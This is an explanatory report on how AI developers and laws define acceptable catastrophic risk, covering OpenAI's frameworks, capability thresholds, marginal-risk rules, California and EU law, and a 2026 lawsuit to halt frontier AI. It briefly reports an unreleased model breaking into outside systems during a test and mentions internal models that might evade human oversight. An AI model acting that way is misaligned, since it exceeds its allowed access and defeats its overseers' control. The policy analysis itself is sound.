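OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 describes the acceptable level of risk in words. The company won't deploy a model with a specified dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a committee of the board, approve or reject the recommendation. The company that wants to release the model therefore also decides whether it is safe enough. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model got into outside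 systems during a test.

No leading company seems to have published the highest probability of catastrophe that it would accept. MIRI's engineer distinguishes inherent risk, which is the risk without precautions, from residual risk, which remains after precautions are taken. The engineer knew of no major AI lab that had published an estimate of the residual risk from its work. Companies in other industries rarely publish such estimates either, as the engineer admits, but they aren't risking everyone's lives.

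### Low ratings and high personal estimates

Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of the pilot report that found a "very low" risk. Less than a year later, he put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10%. The two judgments are compatible because the report covered one company's models at one point in time, while his estimate covers whatever anyone builds in the next decade.

Small risks can also add up. If a company released five models a year, and each had a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be 9.5%. With five such companies, the chance would be the same if the risk per model were 1 in 2,500, which many people would call very low. Hubinger probably doesn't think of the danger this way, since he worries mainly about systems that don't exist yet.

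There is no formal assessment of the total risk, partly because nobody can add up ratings such as "low" and "very low". Each company also reports on its own systems and can't inspect its competitors', and future models can't be tested. A nuclear regulator can collect the assessments of every plant in the country and add them together, but no government agency seems to have that job for AI. Companies have little reason to volunteer, because one that formally put the total at 10% would provide evidence to anybody who wanted to sue it.

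### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues point out that the wording let companies define a threshold by a model's capabilities or by an estimate of risk. Companies have mostly chosen capabilities. The remaining risk then depends on the safeguards, which might fail 1 time in 10 at one company and 1 time in 10,000 at another with the same threshold.

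Ziosi and colleagues write that organizations in other industries usually decide how much risk is acceptable before they measure anything. They warn that emerging AI practices often depart from established risk management and may undermine it. For example, a company can follow capability thresholds without ever deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Companies can also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. This is sometimes sensible, since a model that repeats a poison recipe found in every library adds little danger. But OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more careful than the competitor, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

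Those conditions help, but the baseline can still rise. Suppose each new model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and each developer's baseline includes the risk its competitors have already added. After 20 releases the yearly risk could be 1 in 500 higher, even though every developer kept to the limit. Aircraft makers can't justify a weak wing by showing that another company has sold a weaker one.

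### What the law requires

No law in force seems to set a numerical limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. California's law on advanced AI, for example, took effect in January 2026. According to the technology site TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law gives figures for the size of a catastrophe but describes its likelihood only as a "foreseeable and material risk".

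The European Union's AI Act has a lower computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues quote its requirement that developers of the most capable general-purpose models take measures "proportionate to the risks". For a separate group of systems, which includes hiring software, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act attaches no number to either phrase.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with both laws. It applies to released models and to some internal ones that might evade human oversight. The laws require companies to explain how they manage the risk, but not to show that it is below any particular level.

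OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. It has also proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before they passed each limit. OpenAI thus accepts that the developer bears the burden of proof. But the proposal doesn't specify where the limits should be or what evidence would be enough, which would determine how heavy that burden was.

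### The lawsuit of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on the state's law against unfair business practices and also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

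The nonprofits use the companies' own warnings as evidence. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to disaster, and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Amodei's 25% and Altman's apparent joke in 2015 about the end of the world. They also cite Anthropic's warning, in a document filed that week for its planned sale of shares, that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

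Plaintiffs in a civil lawsuit normally have to prove their case, so the nonprofits have the burden of proof that a licensing law would place on the companies. The leaders' statements may help them, because courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own words against it. Russell, by contrast, was repeating other people's words. But a state judge could object that the probabilities lack support, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers did in Musk's case. The statements are better evidence that the leaders knew of a danger than of how large that danger is.

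Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. None had filed an answer by the next day. In September, OpenAI responded to a similar request from Florida, which wants a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Its spokesman said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that rules should apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company". Eight other states have asked courts to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, which would put the burden of proof on OpenAI.

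The companies also face the opposite accusation. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust case, also from September, which alleges that four of them coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. If that claim succeeds, companies that agree to wait for better evidence of safety could be breaking the law. A government could remove that problem by requiring all of them to wait.
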